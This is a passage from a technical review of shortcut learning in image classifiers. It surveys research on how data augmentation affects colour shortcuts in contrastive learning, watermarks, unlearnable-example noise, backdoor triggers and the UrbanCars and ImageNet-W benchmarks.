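That exchange rate applies to ordinary test accuracy and probably overstates how much augmentation helps against shortcuts. A shifted copy of a photograph of a cow on grass still shows grass, while a new photograph might show a cow on a beach, and ordinary test images would not reveal this difference.

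### How matching two views makes colour a shortcut

The clearest case of augmentation removing a shortcut comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. In contrastive learning, a common form of it, the network has to recognise which two altered views come from the same photograph. SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, works as follows:

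1. Take a batch of N photographs and make two random views of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring.
2. Pass every view through an encoder, usually ResNet-50, and then through a small additional network called the projection head.
3. Adjust both networks so that each view's output is more similar to its partner's than to those of the other 2(N − 1) views.
4. After training, discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

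The loss for view i with partner j is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two outputs and the sum covers every view k except i itself. The temperature τ sets how much the most similar wrong candidates count. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, each view has 8,190 wrong candidates. To measure what the encoder has learned, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output, this time with labels. The SimCLR accuracies below come from this test.

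The label in this task is the identity of the photograph, and colour is a shortcut to it. Two crops of a cow in a meadow contain similar amounts of green and brown, even if one shows the head and the other mostly grass. Chen and colleagues found that histograms of the crops' pixel intensities were enough on their own to tell images apart. A network can therefore match crops from the same photograph without learning anything about cows. Colour distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each crop, and sometimes removes the colour, so the histograms no longer match.

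Chen and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, but the results support it. The most complete figures come from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which reproduced SimCLR on ImageNet. With random crops alone, accuracy was 40.3%. Adding flips left it at 40.2% and adding blur raised it only to 41.7%, but adding colour distortion raised it to 64.2%. Removing the colour operations from the full set of augmentations lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 45.7%. If variety alone explained the gain, blur should have helped more.

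Changing colours alone is not enough, however. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes SimCLR accuracies of 56.3% for cropping with colour distortion and 18.8% for colour distortion alone. According to its analysis, colour changes bring different images of the same class closer together mainly when a crop shows a single kind of thing. When a view contains several kinds, the differences in content remain.

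### The same distortion with and without labels

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour distortion and trained ordinary supervised networks with the same augmentations.

| Augmentation | SimCLR accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion at 1/8 strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 strength | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 strength | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
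| Full strength with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

Stronger distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered the supervised network's by 1.3. Longer training recovered about half a point of the supervised network's drop. A colour histogram is a much weaker shortcut when training uses class labels, because photographs of the same class vary in colour, and an object's colour can be useful evidence of what it is. The distortion therefore harmed the supervised network and brought it little benefit, at least on ordinary test images.

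AutoAugment was the best choice for supervised training but did worse in SimCLR than simple colour distortion at half strength, possibly because its colour operations change saturation, brightness and contrast but do not rotate the hue, so a meadow usually stays green. RandAugment uses almost the same operations and also lacks hue rotation, so it may be a poor defence against a shortcut based on hue, even at high strength.

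The harm from the colour shortcut also depends on the training task. *Bootstrap your own latent* introduced BYOL, which trains a network to predict its representation of one view from the other, without comparing them to other photographs. Removing the colour operations lowered BYOL's score by 9.1 points and SimCLR's by 22.2. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) further reduced BYOL's dependence on colour changes by adding a second task, recognising how far an image had been rotated. On CIFAR-10, leaving out colour changes lowered BYOL's score by 3.4% without the rotation task and 0.61% with it.

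### The cost for tasks that need colour

A network trained to ignore colour changes may lose the ability to tell a red flower from a blue one. SimCLR limits this loss by discarding the projection head, the part trained directly to ignore the distortions. Chen and colleagues tested how much information about the alterations remained before and after the head. A small classifier could identify which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where guessing would give 25%. For telling colour images from greyscale ones, the figures were 99.3% and 97.4%, with 80% for guessing. This second comparison does not show how well the encoder distinguishes red flowers from blue ones, because a classifier can detect that an image has colour without identifying which colour.

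An augmentation that removes a shortcut can also remove features that other tasks need. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of the aurora. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the representations worse for clustering and other tasks, so the final version left it out.

### When one feature suppresses another

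Colour is one example of a wider problem. If the views share two features and either is enough to match them, a network may learn the easier one and neglect the other. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) called this feature suppression in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* and built three datasets to study it.

In the first, they overlaid a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeated at nine fixed places, and then applied the usual SimCLR crops and colour distortion. As they used more distinct digits, the encoder became better at recognising digits, and its accuracy on the objects in the photographs fell steeply. Supervised networks trained on the same images with ImageNet labels were hardly affected. Augmentation that dealt well with colour histograms failed against the digits because their shapes survive a change of colour and often a crop.

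Each image in the second dataset had two digits on a blank 112×112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. All networks were trained with random crops. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could then recognise the small digit.

| Training | Large digit 20 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
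| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the smaller digit once the other digit was three times as wide. This resembles the preference for larger shapes that Hermann and colleagues found in supervised networks, but is far more extreme. A lower temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

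The third dataset added channels of random bits that were identical in both views and unaffected by augmentation. A few bits were enough to disable contrastive learning. In a batch of 1,024 images, ten random bits leave each image with only about one other that has the same code, so a model can nearly solve the matching task from the bits alone and gains little from using the picture. The bits barely affected a generative model trained to reconstruct its input. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. The bits are a worst case, since no photograph contains a signal that cropping and colour changes cannot alter.

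Later studies found the same pattern and some ways to influence it. In *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), SimCLR and a similar method were trained on images that combined digits with CIFAR photographs. They learned the digits and neglected the photographs. On artificial images that varied in colour, texture and shape, they learned colour and texture but did poorly on shape. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) made the matching task harder by giving more weight to similar wrong candidates. Networks then learned texture and shape better but colour worse. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy irrelevant feature can crowd out the class feature when the representation has too few dimensions. In its experiments, a larger representation reduced the problem.

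In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) watermarked every image with its own patch of random pixels in the top left corner, covering about a ninth of the area. SimCLR's accuracy fell by 60 points to 10.0% on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and from 15.3% to 0.1% on ImageNet. Guessing would do as well on both. The accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, changed by less than one point on either dataset.

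These figures are weak evidence about strong augmentation, because Wang and colleagues used only horizontal flips and crops that kept at least 80% of the image, with no colour distortion. By geometry, such a crop always leaves at least about a third of the patch in view. Crops down to 8% of the image would often remove the patch from one view or both, and colour distortion would alter its pixel values. The encoder also had only three convolutional layers, which explains the low ImageNet accuracy even without the patch. The experiment does show how completely a watermark can dominate the learned features when augmentation leaves it in place.

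### Watermarks that indicate the class

Watermarks sometimes become shortcuts by accident in supervised training. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known dataset in which the horse pictures had a photographer's watermark in the lower right corner, and a model learned to identify horses by the watermark.

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, added such marks deliberately, to make published images useless for training. They tried three kinds:

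- **Watermarks.** Handwritten digits spelled out the number of the class, blended into the picture at 50% opacity. The handwriting varied from image to image.
- **Pixel patterns.** Each class had its own scattered set of values raised to maximum brightness, on average 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.
- **Brightness patterns.** Overlapping squares, arranged differently for each class, made parts of the picture lighter or darker by about 10% each.

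On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 exceeded 70% accuracy on clean test images when trained on unmodified images, but stayed below about 40% when the training images carried any one of the three marks. On ImageNet, accuracy was under 30% with the watermarks and pixel patterns and more than 50% without them.

Evtimov and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with what they call aggressive augmentation: random 28×28 crops, flips, rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10% and changes in brightness and contrast. They report that the best achievable accuracy stayed the same except with the brightness pattern, which lost its effect and let the network train normally. To counter this, they recommend making the pattern stronger, with changes of 30% per square.

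The difference makes sense because the faint brightness pattern depended on exact positions and small differences in tone, both of which the augmentation changed. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after a rotation of 30 degrees, and the network already had to learn the digit in many forms because handwriting varies. The pattern's faintness probably mattered too, since faint features are slow to learn in the model of Shen and colleagues and have little advantage to lose. These operations resemble a mild RandAugment, and ordinary augmentation of this kind seems to be a weak defence against a bold mark.

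Müller and colleagues added shortcuts that imitate mistakes in data collection: specks of dust on the lens, a slight colour cast and a distortion around the border, each linked to the class. They fine-tuned a pretrained network with centre crops, vertical flips and random shifts, then tested it on clean images.

| Dataset | No shortcut | Dust | Colour cast | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 87.2% | 88.1% | 47.5% | 84.2% |
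| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 78.5% | 47.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 54.5% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Chest X-rays (three classes) | 93.7% | 35.8% | 34.1% | 35.0% |

All the networks were trained with augmentation, so the table cannot show how much it helped, only which shortcuts still did harm despite it. The colour cast did great damage on every dataset, as expected, since flips and shifts leave colour unchanged. Dust, a small local cue, did no harm on ImageNette but reduced accuracy on the X-rays almost to chance. Müller and colleagues note that shortcuts are especially powerful when the real task is hard. The strength of augmentation needed against a given mark may therefore depend on how hard the real task is as much as on the mark.

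### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Experimenters can establish cause with a planted shortcut because they can remove the mark and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so they know what an unaffected network would achieve. They can also move the mark by itself, as Shen and colleagues did. The improvement from moving only the row of pixels is therefore evidence for the mechanism, but a poor guide to how much RandAugment would help against a background, which changes together with the object.

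The colour histogram in SimCLR is closer to a natural shortcut, since nobody added it to the photographs. Augmentation worked there because most objects are recognisable in the wrong colours. Colour distortion would help less against a shortcut such as grass in the background, because it hides the green but leaves the texture.

Networks may also rely on planted marks and backgrounds to different degrees. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes. Some versions showed objects alone, and others included the natural backgrounds, class-linked watermarks or both. The test images had random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Networks trained on objects alone did well, those trained with watermarks did somewhat worse, and those trained with natural backgrounds did worst.

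The watermarks varied in font, size and position, which may have weakened them much as augmentation would. A fixed mark might have been a stronger shortcut relative to the background. With both shortcuts present in training, accuracy was between the results for each one alone. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut may lead a network to rely more on a strong one. If so, random augmentation that hides a watermark could make a network more dependent on the background.

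## Experiments on training data with imperceptible shortcuts added

The watermarks and other marks that researchers add for experiments are usually visible. Unlearnable data contain shortcuts that people can't see. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed them as a way to publish photographs that companies could not use to train, for example, face recognition systems. Every image carries a perturbation that predicts its label and changes each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues call it error-minimising noise. For CIFAR-10, they generated it as follows:

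1. Train a network for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Adjust the noise in each image, within the limit of 8, to make the network's error on that image as small as possible.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the images.

A network trained from scratch on images with these shortcuts soon has almost no training error left to correct, so it learns little about the pictures themselves. ResNet-18 trained this way reached 19.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.8% after training on the original images and 10% for random guessing.

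Adding imperceptible shortcuts to every training image is a severe test of augmentation because the network can classify the whole training set using only the shortcuts. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions, such as cows on beaches, and a few exceptions help a lot. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly above the 84.3% from training on the clean 20% alone.

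### Evidence that the perturbations act as shortcuts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. It fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% of four other kinds, whereas a linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean images. The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable, which makes them far easier to learn than the images. Yu and colleagues then generated simple separable patterns without a network, and these degraded training just as much.

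However, added noise does not have to be linearly separable to be easy to learn. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained linear classifiers on whole perturbed images. For autoregressive noise, which a fixed formula generates from neighbouring pixels, the classifier fitted 47.0% of the images, about the same as for clean ones. A two-layer network fitted 96.8%.

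Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. Their shortcut changes a single pixel, at the same position and to the same colour in every image of a class. For each class, they searched all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours for the change that was largest and most consistent across the images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 15.6% accuracy on clean test images.

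Wu and colleagues then shuffled the perturbations among the training images, so that most pictures carried a perturbation from another class, and counted how often a network gave the perturbation's label. Networks trained on clean images did so about 10% of the time, as expected by chance. The network trained with error-minimising noise did so 48.97% of the time. It recognised only 25% of the training images without noise, so the images where it did not follow the noise are not evidence that it had learned the pictures. The network trained with the one-pixel shortcut gave the perturbation's label 72.43% of the time, which means that one pixel usually outweighed the rest of the picture.

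Zhu and colleagues found even stronger reliance in a similar test. When they added error-minimising noise associated with one class to images of another, their network predicted the noise's class 99.9% of the time. The network had learned almost nothing about the pictures themselves, since it was only 10.0% accurate on clean test images.

### Accuracy under each defence

The table below shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after ResNet-18 was trained on perturbed ones. It includes two further sources, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, a benchmark of nine kinds of perturbation, and Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, which introduced a defence called UEraser. Three of the methods are new here:

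- **Fast AutoAugment** uses a learned policy of the AutoAugment kind, found by a cheaper search.
- **UEraser-Lite** applies a fractal-based distortion, a random reordering of the colour channels and TrivialAugment to every image. **UEraser-Max** makes several such versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest error.
- **Adversarial training** adds to each image the small perturbation that most increases the network's error, usually within the same limit as the noise or half of it.

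| Training method | Noise per image, Huang and colleagues | Noise per image, Wu and colleagues | Noise per image, *APBench* | Noise per image, *Learning the Unlearnable* | Noise per class, Huang and colleagues | One pixel, Wu and colleagues | One pixel, *APBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops and flips only | 19.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 21.2% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 14.7% |
| Cutout | 19.3% | 25.8% | 18.8% | – | 14.6% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
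| Mixup | 58.5% | 38.2% | 31.1% | – | 17.6% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
| CutMix | 22.4% | – | 22.3% | – | 16.2% | – | 64.7% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.7% | – | – | – | 22.9% | – | – |
| TrivialAugment | – | – | – | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| RandAugment | – | 51.7% | – | – | – | 71.2% | – |
| RandAugment and Cutout | – | 36.3% | – | – | – | 79.7% | – |
| UEraser-Lite | – | – | – | 90.8% | – | – | – |
| UEraser-Max | – | – | 93.6% | 95.2% | – | – | 78.0% |
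| Adversarial training | – | 83.0% | 82.5% | 86.2% | – | 11.1% | 15.0% |

"Noise" here means error-minimising noise. Even the weakest row includes the standard small crops and flips. Zhu and colleagues measured 10.1% with no augmentation.

With its default settings, RandAugment recovered about 43% of the accuracy lost to the noise and 70% of that lost to the single pixel. TrivialAugment recovered about 38% of the loss from the noise. Random augmentation of this strength therefore weakens an imperceptible shortcut considerably but leaves the network far below normal accuracy. The Mixup results vary too much to support a firm conclusion. Huang and colleagues report 58.5%, well above the two later measurements.

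Cutout raised accuracy from 15.6% to 61.7% when the shortcut was a single pixel, but had almost no effect when the shortcut was noise covering the whole image. Its square hides any given pixel in at most about a quarter of views, but this was enough to help, presumably because the network could classify those views only by using the picture. With the noise, at least three quarters of the shortcut remains visible around the square. Adding Cutout to RandAugment lowered accuracy on the noisy images from 51.7% to 36.3%, probably because the square hid parts of the object while the remaining noise still indicated the label.

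Adversarial training showed the opposite pattern. It can counteract noise that changes each colour value by at most 8, but not a pixel changed to an extreme colour. A defence that works against one imperceptible shortcut may therefore fail against another.

*APBench* did not test RandAugment, but it found that the weaker augmentations Cutout, CutMix and Mixup failed against seven of its nine kinds of perturbation, with accuracy never above 43.1%. The exceptions were the one-pixel shortcut and a kind of noise that left accuracy at 70% even without a defence. With UEraser-Max, accuracy was between 78% and 94% on all nine.

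### One perturbation per class or one per image

Huang and colleagues also made error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, and augmentation was much less effective against it. Fast AutoAugment raised accuracy to only 22.9%, compared with 42.7% when each image had its own noise. The network has many more opportunities to learn a pattern shared by all 5,000 images of a class.

One of their further experiments, which supports this explanation, used two noise patterns for each class and gave each image one of them at random. Fast AutoAugment then raised accuracy to 56.2%. The noise predicted the label as well as before, but each pattern appeared half as often. According to the theory of Shen and colleagues, this doubles the time the network needs to learn each pattern.

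Noise made separately for each image can still contain a pattern common to the class, so it is more like noise made for a whole class than its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues compared the noise in pairs of images using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For error-minimising noise made separately for each image, the average was 0.12 within a class and 0.002 between classes. For another kind, NTGA, which uses a mathematical approximation of how networks learn, the averages were 0.78 and 0.23.

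The advantage of shared noise also depends on the network and the augmentation. In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DeepAA, a learned policy that applies several layers of operations. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 56.1% when each image had its own noise and 41.5% when the noise was shared within each class. With the deeper ResNet-50, the two were almost equal, at 51.0% and 51.7%.

### Why stronger colour and geometric changes help

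Small crops and flips shift the noise slightly or mirror it, but leave its colours intact. Networks can learn ordinary objects despite such changes, so they can learn the noise pattern too.

Zhu and colleagues tested the crops and colour changes used in contrastive learning at strengths from 0.2 to 1, where zero would mean random resized crops and flips alone. Accuracy on images with error-minimising noise rose from 44.7% at strength 0.2 to 66.8% at 0.4 and 75.6% at 1. Crops and flips were used at every strength, so the increase must have come from the colour changes. For a noise designed to resist adversarial training, however, accuracy peaked at 80.6% at strength 0.8 and then fell slightly to 79.2%.

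In their experiments, this stronger augmentation also made the shortcut less available. Without it, a small two-layer network fitted 99.8% of the images with error-minimising noise and 57.3% of the clean images. With it, the network fitted only about 27% of either, so the noise no longer made images easier to fit, at least for a network of that size.

Colour is especially important for error-minimising noise. In *APBench*, converting all the training images to greyscale raised accuracy from 20.8% to 92.0%, while blurring them to remove fine detail lowered it to 14.7%. The shortcut therefore seems to be in the differences between colour channels. Greyscale did not work against every shortcut, leaving accuracy at 19.9% for the one-pixel shortcut and at 11.0% for a kind of noise that pushes each image towards a wrong class.

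This may explain why RandAugment recovers only part of the loss. With N = 2, it selects the operation that fades or exaggerates colour for only about 14% of images, and even the strongest setting does not remove colour completely. Other operations, such as solarize, also change colours, but many images keep the original relation between their channels.

Qin and colleagues tested the parts of UEraser-Lite separately on error-minimising noise:

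| Operations added to crops and flips | Accuracy after training on noisy images |
|---|---|
| Fractal distortion | 29.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.8% |
| Fractal distortion and channel reordering | 62.2% |
| TrivialAugment and channel reordering | 69.2% |
| All three | 90.8% |
| All three, with AutoAugment in place of TrivialAugment | 85.6% |

Qin and colleagues found that no single operation was enough. Reordering the channels breaks the link between a colour pattern and a label, and TrivialAugment adds rotations, shears and shifts that change where the noise appears. TrivialAugment recovered far more when every image also received a strong colour change, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry because TrivialAugment also includes colour operations.

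### The cost on clean images

Training on clean images with the same augmentation shows how much the augmentation harms the natural features. The harm was small in these experiments, even for pipelines that removed most of the shortcut's effect.

| Training method | Clean data, crops and flips only | Clean data, with the method | Change in points | Data with error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
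| RandAugment, Wu and colleagues | 94.0% | 94.9% | +0.9 | 51.7% |
| TrivialAugment, Qin and colleagues | 94.8% | 94.5% | −0.3 | 48.8% |
| UEraser-Lite, Qin and colleagues | 94.8% | 93.9% | −0.8 | 90.8% |
| Adversarial training, Wu and colleagues | 94.0% | 82.7% | −11.3 | 83.0% |

RandAugment reached 94.9% accuracy on clean images, so the remaining 43-point gap on noisy images is due to the noise, not to the augmentation damaging the pictures. Adversarial training removes almost all the effect of the noise, but its accuracy is limited to about 83% with or without noise.

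Colour changes were also harmless on average in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023), where colour distortion and greyscale raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 93.2%. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, UEraser-Lite lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 73.2%.

These are net figures, so the benefit of reduced overfitting from augmentation can hide some damage to the core features. Averages can also hide losses in particular classes. Training with augmentation takes longer. Qin and colleagues report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 converged in about 60 passes through the data, while UEraser-Lite needed more than 150.

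### Perturbations built to survive augmentation

People who want their images to stay unlearnable can include augmentation when they generate the noise. Gong and colleagues did this in ARMOR. Their method minimises the error on the augmented version of each noisy image instead of on the noisy image itself:

min over θ and δ of L(f(A(x + δ)), y),

where x is the image, y its label, δ the noise, A the augmentation, f a stand-in network with parameters θ, and L the error. The person making the noise doesn't know which augmentation others will use. For each class, ARMOR therefore chooses from 18 operations the one whose effect on training is closest to that of the unaugmented images. It also adds a component to the stand-in network that relates distant parts of an image.

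For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise added, DeepAA raised accuracy from 25.1% to 56.1%. With ARMOR noise, DeepAA raised it only from 12.9% to 28.8%, and accuracy was 22.9% with Fast AutoAugment and 21.2% with Mixup. ARMOR noise was therefore not immune to augmentation, but a model with 28.8% accuracy is of little use.

Gong and colleagues tested ARMOR mostly against mixing augmentations and learned policies. Both learned policies favour operations that keep images similar to the originals, as measured by a network, and these operations may also preserve much of the noise. The tests did not include RandAugment, UEraser or conversion to greyscale, so they don't establish that ARMOR remains effective under the strongest colour changes.

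Qin and colleagues tested their own defence, UEraser, against error-minimising noise generated through various combinations of its operations. In the worst case, accuracy with UEraser fell from 93.4% to 89.1%, and with UEraser-Lite from 90.8% to 82.5%. Noise generated through all three operations was also less effective under ordinary training, where accuracy rose from 21.2% to 44.3%. Because the size of the noise is limited, making it resist many distortions seems to weaken it against ordinary training.

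Altering more pixels per image can also defeat random augmentation. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy with RandAugment fell from 71.2% with one altered pixel to 46.5% with two and 34.7% with three. They also combined the single pixel with error-minimising noise, so models could still use one shortcut when a defence weakened the other. Accuracy was then 39.6% with RandAugment, 10.6% with adversarial training and 46.2% with both.

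### Learned and random policies in 2026

The defence can also adapt to the noise. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) trained a network on perturbed images until it relied on the shortcut. They then adjusted an augmentation policy of up to 18 operations to increase that network's error, with penalties for changing the image too much. An operation that destroys the shortcut should increase the error sharply.

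They compared this learned policy with random sampling from the same operations and with UEraser. For the first 50 of 200 passes through the data, all three methods made several versions of each image and trained on the one with the highest error. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with the policy learned from error-minimising noise.

| Training data | Learned policy | Random sampling | UEraser |
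|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Error-minimising noise | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| NTGA noise | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |
| DeepConfuse, noise from a generator network | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |

The policy learned from error-minimising noise was slightly better than random sampling on that noise and much worse on the other three. The small advantage disappeared with ResNet-50, where the two methods scored 83.1% and 83.2%. When Dang and colleagues learned a new policy from NTGA noise, it scored 85.9% on that noise, against 80.3% for random sampling. Learning a policy therefore helps if the shortcut is known in advance, but random operations are safer otherwise.

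Choosing the hardest version early in training greatly improved accuracy on clean test images. With the learned policy but without this selection, accuracy stayed near 25% because many of the sampled operations left the shortcut usable. This fits the theory of Shen and colleagues, since a network trained on some views with the shortcut intact may learn the shortcut before it learns much about the objects.

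UEraser was the most consistent defence in this comparison but had the lowest accuracy on clean images, 2.9 points below random sampling. Its accuracy on error-minimising noise was well below the 93.4% reported in the original paper, probably because Dang and colleagues used different training settings. Zhu and colleagues measured only 47.5% accuracy for UEraser on noise designed to increase a network's error. Strong augmentation therefore restores much of the lost accuracy on most known perturbations, but not reliably on all.

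### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker adds to some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. The trigger is also a shortcut, but the network still learns to recognise the pictures themselves from the remaining images. As Huang and colleagues note, a backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean images, so researchers measure how often the trigger still produces the attacker's label.

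In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues argued in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that augmentations such as Mixup and CutMix greatly weaken poisoning and backdoor attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. *APBench* later showed that this does not extend to unlearnable data, where the same two augmentations left accuracy below 50% for most perturbations. This does not contradict the claim about backdoors, because a network is much less likely to ignore the image content when only a small share of the images contain a trigger.

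## Benchmarks with more than one shortcut

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of shortcut at a time, but ordinary photographs often contain several. A network that loses one cue may use another instead of learning to recognise the object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built two benchmarks to test this and found that common augmentations often weakened one shortcut and strengthened another.

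### City cars and country cars

UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures with two classes: urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in the centre and a smaller object to its right. The background and the object can each be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or rural (a forest road, a cow). The square around the car covers a quarter of the picture and the square around the object covers a sixteenth, which leaves at least 69% for the background.

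In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025) reports that both match in 3,610 of the 4,000 training pictures per class, only the object matches in 190, only the background matches in another 190, and neither matches in 10. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the pictures in which both cues are wrong, so it can hide a trade-off between them. Li and colleagues therefore start from in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set, and measure three differences from it:

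- **Background gap:** accuracy on pictures where only the background is wrong, minus in-distribution accuracy.
- **Object gap:** the same for pictures where only the nearby object is wrong.
- **Combined gap:** the same for pictures where both are wrong.

A more negative gap means the network relies more on the cue. The table gives averages over six runs with ResNet-50. The last column is the in-distribution accuracy plus the combined gap.

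| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy with both cues wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4% |
| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 | 36.5% |
| Cutout | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | 26.4% |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 | 28.0% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 10.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so all of these networks usually classified images by the background and the object when both conflicted with the car, and none of the four augmentations came close to fixing this.

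CutMix shows the clearest trade-off. It more than halved the object gap but nearly tripled the background gap, leaving the network at about chance when only the background was wrong. AugMix reduced the background gap by a third and increased the object gap by 0.9 points. That increase is weak evidence because each gap depends on only 250 test pictures, so 0.9 points is about two pictures. The slightly larger background gap with Cutout is weak evidence for the same reason. Mixup slightly reduced all three gaps.

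The augmentations also differed in strength. Li and colleagues applied Cutout with a probability of 0.1. For Mixup, they used α = 0.2, which gives one image more than 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of the blends. For CutMix, they drew the proportions evenly from the whole range. The small effects of Cutout and Mixup may therefore be due to their mild settings. Li and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation images with shortcut labels to choose when to stop training, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcuts could not do.

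They did not test RandAugment. Its closest relative in the table is AugMix, a milder pipeline with several of the same operations.

### Why pasting patches can strengthen the background

Li and colleagues attribute the CutMix result to its labels, which are weighted by the area each image covers. Suppose CutMix pastes a patch from a country image into the corner of an urban one, covering 30% of the urban image. The patch may contain only forest, but the new label is still 30% country. The only visible car is urban, so the network cannot predict that 30% from the car, but it can from the area of forest. It therefore lowers its error by measuring how much of each background is visible.

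The nearby object indicates area less reliably because it is small, and a pasted patch often misses it or covers it completely. This may be why the object gap shrank.

CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 73.9% with standard training to 47.4%. Mixup and Cutout raised it slightly, to 75.7% and 74.9%. These results fit the explanation but do not show that the labels are the cause. A more direct test would use a version of CutMix that pastes the same patches but keeps only the label of the image covering the larger area.

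### A watermark that indicates "carton"

The second benchmark uses a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

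ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters added to every picture. The line runs across the centre and spans nearly the full width. The benchmark has two main measures:

- **Watermark gap:** accuracy with the watermark minus accuracy without it, over all 1,000 classes.
- **Carton gap:** how much accuracy on cartons rises when the watermark is added.

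For the standard ResNet-50, the watermark gap was −26.7 points and the carton gap was +40. The network often labelled watermarked birds and sharks as cartons. The watermark gap shrank to −12.3 with Korean characters and −6.4 with the English word "shortcut", so the network responded to text in general but most strongly to text that resembled the original watermark.

More training data did not remove the shortcut. Most versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, had a carton gap of +12 to +16. Li and colleagues found the same kind of watermark on carton pictures in LAION, one of the very large collections used to train CLIP.

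### Training the whole network or only the last layer

Li and colleagues tested the augmentations on ImageNet-W in two ways, with very different results. They used augmentation in the full training of one set of networks. For the other set, they took a network that had been trained the standard way, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer with augmentation.

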